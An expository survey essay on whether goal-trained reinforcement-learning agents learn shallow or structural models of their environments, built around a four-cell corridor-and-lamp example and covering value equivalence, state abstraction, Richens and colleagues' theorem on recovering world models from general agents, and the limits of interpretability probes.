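# Whether goal-trained AI agents learn shallow models of their tasks, and whether interpretability can detect it

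## What it means for an agent's model of its task to be shallow

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a board game, a warehouse or a web browser. At every step it observes the environment's state, meaning the facts that affect what can happen next, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Training changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this sum, for a policy π and a starting state s, as the value V_π(s). A state that gives no reward itself can still have a high value because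 rewarding states lie a few moves beyond it.

The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), also called the environment's dynamics, gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It is a property of the environment, and an agent does not necessarily need a model of it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a policy, a reward signal and a value function as elements of a reinforcement learning system, and a model of the environment as an optional element. "Model-free" methods do without this model and, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, learn the best action for each state directly from interaction.

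An agent is rewarded for results, and it may achieve them with very little information about how its environment works. Such an agent has a shallow task model, meaning that what it has learned serves the training goal but omits, fragments or does not use knowledge of the environment's workings. A structural model captures the environment's general rules, so it also supports goals and situations absent from training. Most cases will fall between the two. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that understanding comes in degrees, from rote memorisation to a compact model that predicts well across a wide range of conditions.

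### A corridor with a lamp

A toy environment illustrates the difference. A corridor has four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, and a lamp that is on or off. The agent can go left, go right, or toggle the lamp. Going left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An episode can start in any of the other three cells, with the lamp on or off. The agent therefore acts in six states with three actions in each, so there are 18 transitions to know, all deterministic.

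The policy "always go right" is optimal here because it reaches cell 4 from every starting point in the fewest possible moves. It requires no information about the agent's position or the lamp's state. It is a heuristic, a local rule that works in some situations without representing why it works.

Now change the goal to "enter cell 4 with the lamp off". When the lamp happens to start off, the old policy still succeeds. When it starts on, the old policy fails every time, and nothing the agent kept from training helps it do better, since it has no record that the lamp matters or that toggling switches it. Retraining on the new goal would repair this, but only just: the policy "toggle if the lamp is on, otherwise go right" is now optimal, and it still makes no use of position. Each goal calls for its own slice of the environment. (The next section works through the value calculations behind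 this.)

### What the training signal contains

The corridor also shows why the training method matters. An agent that learns from reward receives a reward of 1 at the end of an episode, and that number carries no information about the lamp.

Imitation learning replaces the reward with an expert to copy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, typically from recorded pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. An expert who wants to reach cell 4 walks right, so the recordings contain only "right" actions and no toggles, and a learner can copy them perfectly with the same constant rule. Some datasets also record the resulting state, but the learner still has to approximate the expert's policy.

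Training by prediction instead gives the learner a state and an action, has it predict the next state, and reduces the difference between the prediction and what happened. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In the corridor, a predictor that ignored the lamp would be wrong about part of every next state. But a predictor learns only what its data contains. One trained on the expert's walks would never see a toggle, so it could predict that the lamp never changes and make no errors on that data.

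These categories overlap in practice. Murphy classifies training a language model to predict text as self-supervised learning, distinct from reinforcement learning. But when the text records someone pursuing a goal, predicting the next word partly means imitating that person.

### Where things are, and what will happen if

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" lacks a precise definition, and Zidan and colleagues find two usages. Researchers in reinforcement learning often mean a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Elsewhere in AI, the term tends to mean a general-purpose simulator that can also answer questions about what would have happened otherwise.

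A third usage, "world model", causes more trouble because researchers define it differently. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, say a network has a world model if a simple function can recover some meaningful aspect of the world's current state from the network's internal activity. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose control network encodes the robot's place on a floor plan. They deliberately do not require the network to be able to predict the results of actions, leaving that for future work. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do require it. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function with bounded error, so a description of the present state alone does not qualify.

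The stricter sense of "world model" suits the question of shallowness better. In this sense, a world model is information inside the agent from which the environment's transitions can be predicted, such as "toggling in cell 2 with the lamp on leads to cell 2 with the lamp off". A record of the current state alone, such as "cell 2, lamp on", is a state representation. An agent could track its position and the lamp perfectly and still have no information about what toggling does. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, often find evidence of state representations, which is easy to mistake for evidence of a world model.

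### Coverage, organisation and use

An agent's model of its task can fall short in what it covers, how it is organised or how the agent uses it, and these shortfalls are independent of one another.

A model's coverage is the set of variables and situations it includes. An agent might learn exactly how left and right work, and plan by using that knowledge to simulate sequences of moves until it finds one that reaches the goal. This agent has general rules and acts on them, but its model doesn't include the lamp at all.

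Organisation concerns whether the agent holds its knowledge as a few general rules or as many local ones. A second agent might store all 18 transitions as separate entries in a table and plan by looking them up. The table covers the four-cell corridor completely, but three rules would cover it too: right adds one to the cell number, left subtracts one unless there is a wall, and toggle switches the lamp. Freeborn measures the difference by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A hypothesis H compresses data D when L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), that is, when the rule plus whatever it leaves unexplained is shorter than the data alone. In a corridor of a hundred cells, the table would need 594 entries, while the rules would stay almost the same length. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next tic-tac-toe board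 perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

Use means that the agent's choices depend on the knowledge it holds. A third agent might contain all three rules in one part of its network, while the part that outputs actions always outputs "right". Li and colleagues describe a general version of this case. It is mathematically possible for a network's internal activity to divide into two portions, where one contains a world model and the rest of the computation depends only on the other. They think this could easily be a problem in practice, because in a large network some simple function will often pick out an aspect of the world that the output never depends on. Richens and colleagues similarly caution that their theorem about capable agents establishes that a policy encodes a world model, but not whether the agent uses that model for planning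 or anything else.

### Why success does not identify the model

Suppose the three agents just described, and the original one that always goes right, each receive the goal as an input. The table shows how they perform on the training task and on two modified versions of it.

| Agent | What it holds | Enter cell 4 | Enter cell 4 with the lamp off (lamp starts on) | Enter cell 10 of a longer corridor |
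|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-right | One fixed response | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Movement-only | General rules for left and right | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Lookup | 18 separate transitions | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails: no entries past the old corridor |
| Unused-rules | General rules for all three actions, which its choices ignore | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

On the training task, all four walk right until they arrive. Running more episodes of the same kind would not distinguish them, because they do the same thing in every state that occurs in training.

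The always-right agent fails the lamp test but passes the longer corridor test, because its crude habit happens to carry over to the longer corridor while a complete but piecemeal model does not. Success in a new situation is therefore weak evidence of a structural model unless researchers have ruled out the habits that would also succeed there. Three of the rows also match in every column, so neither test can distinguish an agent that has no information about the lamp from one that has it and ignores it.

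The same gap between behaviour and internals appears in real networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, so that one picture displays everything a network does. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search for images, and drew a skull. The researchers trained the other to draw the same skull by gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error. The outputs matched, but the evolved network came close to storing each regularity once and reusing it, while the trained network split single concepts into disconnected, redundant pieces. The result shows that two networks can behave identically across the whole range of inputs and still be organised very differently inside. It does not show how often agents turn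 out like the trained network, because these networks draw pictures rather than act, and Kumar and colleagues call their domain a toy one.

Richens and colleagues argue that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows much less than is often thought. The theorem is famous for supposedly proving that anything able to control a system must be a model of it, which seems to contradict the account above. Richens and colleagues say it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the disorder of its environment must respond to each state in a fixed way. The "model" is this fixed set of responses, which could be the same action in every state, such as "always go right".

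Because behaviour alone leaves many questions about an agent's model unanswered, researchers also examine the agent's network. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to read a chosen quantity, such as the condition of the lamp, from the network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs). An intervention is a deliberate change to those activations to test whether behaviour changes as predicted. Probes mainly give evidence about coverage, and interventions about use. Later sections discuss how far each can be trusted.

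### What depends on the answer

Whether an agent's model is shallow matters in practice because developers can test the agent only in some situations, and they want to predict what it will do out of distribution, in situations unlike those it met in training. They have much more reason to expect sensible behaviour there if the agent has a structural model and uses it than if it has only a collection of local fits. Freeborn recounts a simple test by Gary Marcus, who in 2018 trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network did well on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. Agents built on language models raise the same worry. In one example from *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a model trained only on household tasks was given 50 steps to explore a simulated bedroom, with no goal to pursue, and stopped after its first observation.

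Shallowness also matters for oversight. Richens and colleagues point out that several AI safety proposals rely on an accurate predictive model of the agent and its environment, for instance to check a plan before the agent carries it out. They suggest extracting this model from the agent itself, but an overseer can extract only what the agent knows. Even the best method would reveal nothing about the lamp from the movement-only agent. With the unused-rules agent, a probe might find the lamp's condition clearly encoded in the activations, but the overseer would be wrong to conclude that the agent would switch the lamp off when asked.

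## Why reward alone requires only part of the world

The corridor agent can earn full reward without any information about the lamp. Two bodies of theory explain how general this is. One describes the errors a learned model can contain without spoiling the calculations of an agent that plans with it. The other describes the states that an agent of any kind can treat as identical. Both explain what an agent can get wrong or ignore and still succeed, but they are much less help in predicting what training will produce.

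### Calculating values in the corridor

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has the original goal, with a reward of 1 for entering cell 4. From cell 3, the agent can collect the reward on its next move, so cell 3 has a value of 1 under the best policy. Cell 2 is one step further away and has a value of 0.9, and cell 1 has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The calculation doesn't involve the lamp, so the values are the same whether it is on or off.

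The Bellman operator carries out the calculation one step at a time. It takes a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, and returns an updated function:

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

A is the action that π selects in state s, r(s, A) is its expected reward, S′ is the next state, and E means the average over whatever is random. The new number for a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted old number of the next state. Suppose v starts at 0 everywhere and the policy is "always go right". The first application sets cell 3 to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The second sets cell 2 to 0.9, the third sets cell 1 to 0.81, and after that nothing changes. Repeated applications converge on the policy's true values from any starting function.

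An agent needs the reward function and the transition function to apply the operator. A planning agent doesn't have the real ones, so it uses learned approximations. In the work on value equivalence, "model" means this pair.

### Models that give the same calculations

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that two models should count as different only if the difference shows up in calculations the agent will perform. Choose a set of policies Π and a set of functions F. Two models are value equivalent with respect to Π and F if they yield the same Bellman updates:

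T_π[v] = T̃_π[v] for every policy π in Π and every function v in F

where T uses one model and T̃ uses the other. A model that is value equivalent to the true environment can be wrong about anything that these updates do not depend on.

That allows large errors. Suppose Π contains only "always go right" and F contains only the optimal values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A model in which the lamp goes out after every move passes, because the values are the same with the lamp on or off. A model in which toggling teleports the agent to cell 4 and earns the reward also passes, because "always go right" never toggles and no update uses that entry. An agent that started in cell 1 and planned with this second model would toggle immediately, expecting a reward of 1, and keep toggling forever.

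Adding policies to Π rules out the teleporting model. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the number of actions is finite, Π needs only as many policies as there are actions. Here "always left", "always right" and "always toggle" are enough, so a model that gives correct updates for these three gives correct updates for every policy. But a model can still pass this test with a subtler error. For example, it could predict that toggling in cell 2 moves the agent to cell 1 with probability 10/19 and to cell 3 with probability 9/19. The weighted average of those cells' values, 0.81 and 1, is exactly 0.9, which is also the value of staying in cell 2. The update is therefore correct even though the model is badly wrong about what toggling does.

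F must also include more functions to rule out the scattering model. If F includes a function that is 1 in cell 1 and 0 everywhere else, the scattering model fails, because toggling doesn't actually move the agent. If F also includes a function that is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, only a model that predicts the lamp correctly will pass. The optimal values don't depend on the lamp, so an agent that tests its model only against those values has no function that does.

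The general results follow the same pattern. Enlarging Π or F can only shrink the class of acceptable models or leave it unchanged. A new function has no effect if it is a weighted sum of functions already in F. The true model belongs to the class for every choice of Π and F, and if both sets contain everything, it is the only member. (If the agent can't represent the true model, the class is then empty.)

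Grimm and colleagues also bound how fast the class shrinks. For an environment with |S| states, |A| actions and known rewards, if Π holds m policies and F holds k functions, none of them redundant, at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) numbers in the transition function remain free. The corridor has three actions and seven states, counting "episode over" as a state, so its bound is 7 × (21 − mk). Each new function lowers the bound by 7 with one policy and by 21 with three, so it reaches zero with three policies and seven functions.

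These results concern coverage. The more an agent has to evaluate, the more of the environment its model has to get right. The results don't cover organisation, because the theory treats a model as just a set of predictions, so the table of 18 transitions and the three rules that generate it count as the same model. The theory assumes use, since the updates only matter to an agent that plans with them.

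Grimm and colleagues recommend value equivalence as a way to design models. A model has limited capacity, and they argue that designers should use it for what planning will need. To test this, they collected transitions from small environments with a policy that chose actions at random. They trained some models in the standard way, to assign high probability to the observed transitions, and others to match Bellman updates. Then they planned with each model and scored the resulting policy in the real environment. The models trained to match updates led to better policies in a maze of four rooms, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task. In the maze and the ball game, the advantage was greatest when the researchers restricted capacity most. So a shallow model can be the better engineering choice for a fixed task. The experiments don't show that training on reward leads to a shallow model,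 because the researchers picked the policies and functions themselves and trained the models to match the resulting updates.

### Keeping only the final values

Requiring correct updates for every function forces the model to be perfect, so the agent can no longer ignore anything. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a separate set of functions. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies Π if the value function it implies for each policy π in Π equals the true one (Ṽ_π = V_π). This definition compares values only after the Bellman updates have converged, so a model can be wrong about single steps as long as the errors cancel out.

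Many models can satisfy this definition even if Π contains every policy, and a policy that is optimal in any one of them is also optimal in the environment. Grimm and colleagues trained such models of a four-room maze, picked one at random and ran the maze's optimal policy inside it. The simulated agent made many diagonal moves, which the real maze does not allow, yet the model gave every policy the same values as the maze did. An agent can therefore plan optimally with a model that breaks the rules of its environment. Someone who extracted this model to check the agent's route for obstacles would see a route that the agent could never take.

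The 2021 paper also has a result about superfluous variables. Suppose the state splits into x and y, and no policy in Π has a value that depends on y. A model can then assign any behaviour to y without affecting planning. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example, and the lamp seems to be another.

But the model can leave out the lamp only if Π contains no policies that respond to it. Consider the policy "toggle if the lamp is on, otherwise go right". Starting in cell 1 with the lamp on, this policy reaches cell 4 on its fourth move, so its value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. In a model where toggling does nothing, the policy would toggle forever and have a value of 0. A model that must give the correct value for every policy therefore has to include the lamp, even though the best policy ignores it. Planning with the lamp-free model still works in the corridor, but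 the guarantee of optimal planning does not cover that model, because the guarantee requires correct values for all deterministic policies. Grimm and colleagues explain that they cannot relax this requirement in general, because even a single omitted policy might be the only optimal one.

No real agent trains on every policy. Grimm and colleagues apply their analysis to MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plays board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model (a later section covers tests of that model). With some simplifications and a smoothness assumption, they show that reducing MuZero's training loss also reduces its error in proper value equivalence for the one policy it is following at the time. The teleporting toggle went unnoticed in this single-policy case. Adding a loss term for the values of stored past policies improved MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games by a small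 but significant amount.

### States an agent can treat as the same

Many agents have no separate model to compare with the environment, but we can still work out which distinctions they need to draw. A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns each state to a group, so that the agent treats all the states in a group as one. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of an environment, consisting of its states, actions, transition function, rewards and discount factor. Each kind of abstraction preserves less information than the one before it, so it can merge more states. A short follow-up, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarises all five.

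The table applies all five to the corridor's six non-terminal states, first with the original goal and then with the goal of entering cell 4 with the lamp off.

| What the grouping preserves | Groups needed: enter cell 4 | Groups needed: enter cell 4 with the lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| One-step rewards and transitions between groups | 3 | 6 |
| The value of every action under every policy | 3, if the policies ignore the lamp | 6 |
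| The value of every action under the optimal policy | 3 | 6 |
| The best action and its value | 3 | 5 |
| The best action only | 1 | 2 |

With the original goal, an agent that keeps values needs three groups, one for each cell, but an agent that keeps only the best action needs one, because the best action is "right" in every cell.

Even the grouping that preserves the dynamics drops the lamp, because it preserves only the dynamics between groups. As Grimm and colleagues (2021) describe it, this grouping merges states that have the same immediate rewards and the same transitions into other groups. "Cell 2, lamp on" and "cell 2, lamp off" meet this condition. Going right takes the agent from either one to the group for cell 3, and toggling the lamp keeps it in the group for cell 2. An agent could therefore exactly model everything it distinguishes and still have no record of the lamp.

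The lamp matters for the second goal. With the lamp off, the values of cells 1 to 3 are still 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With the lamp on, the agent needs one extra step to toggle it, so the values fall to 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9. No two of the six states now have the same value for every action, so an agent that keeps those values cannot merge any of the states. An agent that stores only a policy can still merge them into two groups, because it only needs the rule "toggle if the lamp is on, otherwise go right". An agent with several goals must keep the distinctions that each goal requires, and the next section covers a theorem about how much it must keep in total.

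Walsh and colleagues report that an agent that plans using only the groups finds an optimal policy with every kind of abstraction except the coarsest, which keeps only the best action. With that one, planning can produce a suboptimal policy, and so can Q-learning, a standard model-free method. Their example is a grid world whose states have four variables: horizontal position X, vertical position Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour number, with a penalty that grows with the number already reached. An agent that needs the value of every action has to keep the colour along with X and Y, because the colour sets the penalty for an action that the best policy never takes. An agent that needs only the best action and its value can drop the colour, and one that needs only the best action can drop Y as well. But when Walsh and colleagues planned with X alone, the resulting policy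 was suboptimal.

An agent may therefore need more knowledge to find a good policy than to carry it out. X is enough to choose the right move once the optimal policy is known, but not to discover that policy. This leaves open what happens to the knowledge an agent needed while learning a good policy but no longer needs.

### Whether training removes what reward does not require

One answer is that a fully optimised agent will have discarded everything that does not affect its reward. The argument starts from deterministic games in which both players see the whole board, such as Othello. In the limit, training leads to optimal play, which requires at most a value-equivalent model. Further knowledge of the board uses capacity and adds no reward, so optimisation should bypass or eliminate it. Building that knowledge in by hand or supplying the full board as an input would not change this, because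 the agent would still gain nothing from the irrelevant parts.

If Othello had a button that won the game for any player who pressed it on the first turn, the optimal agent would press it, and would need no knowledge of Othello to do so. Chess endgame tables are a real example. These databases give the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, so a program that consults them plays those positions perfectly. Someone had to apply the rules of chess to compute the tables, but the tables themselves contain only positions and results.

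Both examples show that a system can play perfectly without knowing the game, but they don't show a network losing knowledge it once had. The button agent might never have learned Othello, and nobody trained the endgame tables by trial and error.

The argument also assumes that training converges, which may never happen in practice. Developers of large language models stop well short of convergence because further training would be a poor use of computing power. Showing that training removes irrelevant knowledge would require a result about what large, flexible networks end up learning. The theorems on value equivalence only establish which models are acceptable. The true model is always one of them, so the theorems allow shallow models but don't require them.

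Even if an agent reached optimal play, that would determine only what it does. Networks that differ inside can share a policy, as the four corridor agents did on their training task. Which of these networks results from training depends on the biases of training, meaning the kinds of solution that a given architecture, starting point and learning algorithm tend to reach first.

It is also unclear what would remove the unused rules. Training by gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the objective. In the unused-rules agent, changing the part of the network that holds the rules has no effect on reward, so reward does not cause training to alter it. Some other process would have to erase the rules. This could be later learning that overwrites the same weights, or weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.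 How much these processes erase will vary from one training run to the next.

Showing that reward does not require this knowledge is different from showing that training removes it. The theory establishes the first for a given goal, but the second is an empirical claim about agents that had the knowledge to begin with. Training may also never build the knowledge at all, and some of the evidence cited for removal fits this explanation better. For example, probes of Othello networks (described in a later section) recovered the board less well from a network trained on skilled play than from one trained on random legal moves. But the two networks were trained separately, so the comparison cannot show that either of them lost knowledge.

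Designers sometimes train world models explicitly to discard irrelevant information. In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) aimed to build agents for simulated locomotion and robot manipulation whose world models keep only what the task needs. They define this as the variables that directly affect the reward, plus the variables from the previous step that affect them. In the corridor with its original goal, position alone would qualify. They started from Dreamer-V3, which trains its world model to reconstruct observations as well as predict rewards, and they argue that this objective generally fails to isolate the minimal set. They therefore added a mask over the model's internal state. The mask's objective favours accurate reward prediction from the information it lets through and penalises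 it for letting more through.

Feng and colleagues' work is only indirect evidence about agents trained on reward alone, because Dreamer-V3 must also reconstruct its observations, an objective that favors keeping irrelevant details. The work does suggest that designers have some control over how much of the environment an agent models. They can add a reconstruction objective to help it retain knowledge of the environment, or a penalty to encourage a minimal model.

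The argument from the limit is weakest for large pretrained models. Suppose a developer puts a large language model in a robot and trains it further on control tasks. The model starts with much knowledge that those tasks don't require. It also has spare capacity, so learning the tasks would probably not overwrite most of that knowledge. A defender of the argument can concede this and still warn about distillation, in which developers train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one.

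If the smaller model starts from scratch, it learns only from the larger model's outputs on the chosen tasks, so it has no obvious way to learn anything that never affects those outputs. For example, distilling the unused-rules agent on the original corridor task produces an agent that always goes right. A safety check could fail for the same reason if a developer built it to read a large model's representation of some hazard, then deployed a distilled model that lacked that representation.

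## When success across many goals requires a model of the environment

An agent whose only goal is to enter cell 4 can ignore the lamp in the corridor, but an agent that has to handle many goals, some of them about the lamp, can ignore much less of its environment. Richens and colleagues proved a precise version of this claim. If an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can calculate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, to within a known margin of error. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training, so it also applies to model-free agents.

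### What the agent has to be able to do

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must observe the state fully and be able to get from any state to any other. The original corridor does not meet the last condition, because episodes end in cell 4. Suppose instead that the agent can walk back out of cell 4, which makes eight states, and that the lamp's switch is worn, so toggling works with probability 0.7 and otherwise does nothing.

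The agent in this setting receives a goal as input and gets no rewards. A goal consists of one or more sub-goals, each of which specifies some states or actions and when they must occur, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can require several sub-goals in a fixed order, such as "get to cell 2, then toggle the lamp", and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot picks whichever is more likely to work.

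The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve some goal 60% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, so it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

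### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out how likely toggling is to turn the lamp off when the agent is in cell 2 with the lamp on. The evaluator gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- go left first, and then have the toggle work at most k times in 10 tries; or
- go right first, and then have the toggle work more than k times in 10 tries.

Before each try, the agent has to return to cell 2 with the lamp on, which it can always do eventually. Its first move commits it to one of the alternatives but doesn't affect the tries. The agent also can't affect how often the switch works. The best it can do is pick the likelier alternative, so its first move shows which one that is.

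| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The evaluator raises k one step at a time and notes when the agent switches from right to left. Here it switches between 6 and 7. The algorithm takes the midpoint, 6.5 out of 10, and returns an estimate of 0.65, close to the true value of 0.7. More tries would give a finer estimate. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

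An imperfect agent may pick the less likely alternative. But if its failure rate δ is 0.1, it can do so only when that alternative is at least 90% as likely as the other. The two likelihoods are not that close in any row of the table, so this agent would have to make the same choices as an optimal one. A higher failure rate widens the range of k in which the change can occur.

### How accurate the recovered model is

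Each try adds two sub-goals, one for getting back and toggling and one for the outcome. With the opening move, ten tries make a goal of depth 21. Writing P for the true probability of a transition and P̂ for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound is about 0.75 at depth 2, which is uninformative because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5. At depth 50, the bound is about 0.11.

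Even a poor agent reveals a lot if its goals are deep enough. With δ = 0.9, the agent needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet the bound for P = 0.5 falls from 0.32 at depth 50 to 0.03 at depth 5,000. Over thousands of tries, the proportion of successes is almost certain to be close to P. Unless k is close to the expected number of successes, one alternative is therefore almost certain to fail, and even an agent this weak must choose the other to reach its required success rate.

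The bound is zero for transitions that always happen or never happen. If the switch were reliable, one try would be enough, because an agent that bet on the toggle failing would certainly miss its goal. The policy of any agent with δ below 1 on such goals would then be enough to work out every transition in the corridor, including what toggling does to the lamp. The movement-only agent could not achieve a δ below 1 on these goals.

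For a rare transition with P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 50, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the standard while treating the event as impossible. Even an optimal agent would make the same choices on these counting goals as one that believed the event never happened. A goal of depth 49 allows 24 tries, and the chance of seeing no such event in 24 tries is 79%, so "at most zero" is always the better bet. The choices start to differ only at 69 tries, or depth 139. To bring the bound down to a tenth of the probability, the agent would have to be competent at goals of depth about 22,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare accidents that an overseer would most want to know about.

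### Agents that only look one step ahead

The bound breaks down at depth 1, where it divides by zero. Richens and colleagues' second theorem proves that no method can bound a transition probability from a myopic agent's policy, so this isn't a flaw in their own method. A myopic agent is optimal for every goal it must achieve on the next step but has no guaranteed competence at longer goals.

This is because the agent only has to rank actions by how likely they are to lead to each set of target states, and the ranking doesn't reveal those probabilities. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability between 0 and 1. Picking an action still shows that no other action was more likely to succeed, but that isn't enough information to simulate the environment.

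### Recovering a model in practice

Richens and colleagues tested the approach on random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then queried them with a simpler procedure that compares runs of successes with runs of failures. In the corridor, the agent could be offered a choice between three working toggles in a row, with probability 0.34, and a single failed one, with probability 0.30. A good agent would choose the three successes. It would switch to the failure if the goal required four successes in a row, because their probability is only 0.24. These two choices place the switch's reliability between 0.68 and 0.72.

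With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered transition probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Using goals of depth 600 reduced the best-trained agents' error only to 0.031, so the remaining error probably came from what the agents had got wrong. Error also fell as agents handled deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%. This is the same rate as in the theorem, even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so fell outside the theorem's guarantee.

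The experiment is good evidence that the extraction procedure tolerates uneven agents, but not that model-free training produces world models. Each agent was model-based and planned with an explicit model learned from its training data, so there was certain to be a model to find. The procedure had no access to that model and used only the agent's choices.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. Stochastic agents can still reveal the transition probabilities, but only if δ is below one half. An agent that picked its first move by coin toss would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on any of these two-way goals, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 for δ = 0.1, P = 0.5 and depth 49, compared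 with 0.11 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also showed that the result holds when the agent can't fully observe the state and, surprisingly, even when every state looks identical to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true state of the environment and set no time limit. After its opening move, the agent can therefore do no better than wander at random until it has made enough tries, and it might achieve the goal without ever finding out. The only skill involved is working out which alternative is likelier, and the agent still needs the probability to do that.

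The result fails if the goals refer to what the agent can observe. When every state looks the same to the agent, the best policies for such goals don't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover the probabilities from them. Cifuentes adds that penalising slow progress might also make the result false. Both changes would make the goals more realistic, since people usually give agents goals that the agents can check, and want them achieved reasonably soon. The extension therefore supports claims about real agents less strongly than its title suggests.

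Cifuentes' analysis also bears on the original theorem. Counting goals are very close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is unsurprising that an agent needs the answers to do well on them. An agent could be excellent at reaching any cell with the lamp in any condition and still not know how to bet on 10 tries of a worn switch. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is no model-free shortcut to general agents, but this depends on requiring a general agent to be good at such bets. However, their proof needs competence at only a small set of goals for each transition, and they expect that many other sets would work too. Cifuentes confirmed this for goals with just two alternatives, each a run of successes or failures, whereas a counting goal with 10 tries has to allow for all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. It is still unknown whether the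 goals developers train agents on form such a set.

### Adapting to a changed environment

Another test of generality is to change the environment instead of the goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent that copes with enough such changes must have learned a causal model, which records which variables influence which. Unlike a record of which variables normally go together, a causal model can predict what will happen when something interferes with a variable from outside.

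In their setting, the agent makes one decision based on what it observes, and the decision doesn't affect the environment, as is typical when diagnosing a patient. The researchers consider changes that fix a variable at some value, shift it or flip it, as well as random mixtures of these changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain. An evaluator can work out the underlying probabilities by adjusting the mixture until the agent's best decision switches, much as in the lamp example. If the agent decides optimally under every change, its decisions determine the full causal structure among the variables that influence its success, including those it never observes. This holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones. When the agent falls slightly short of optimal, errors in the recovered model grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links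 may be impossible to detect.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out what has changed. To make good decisions from the start, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

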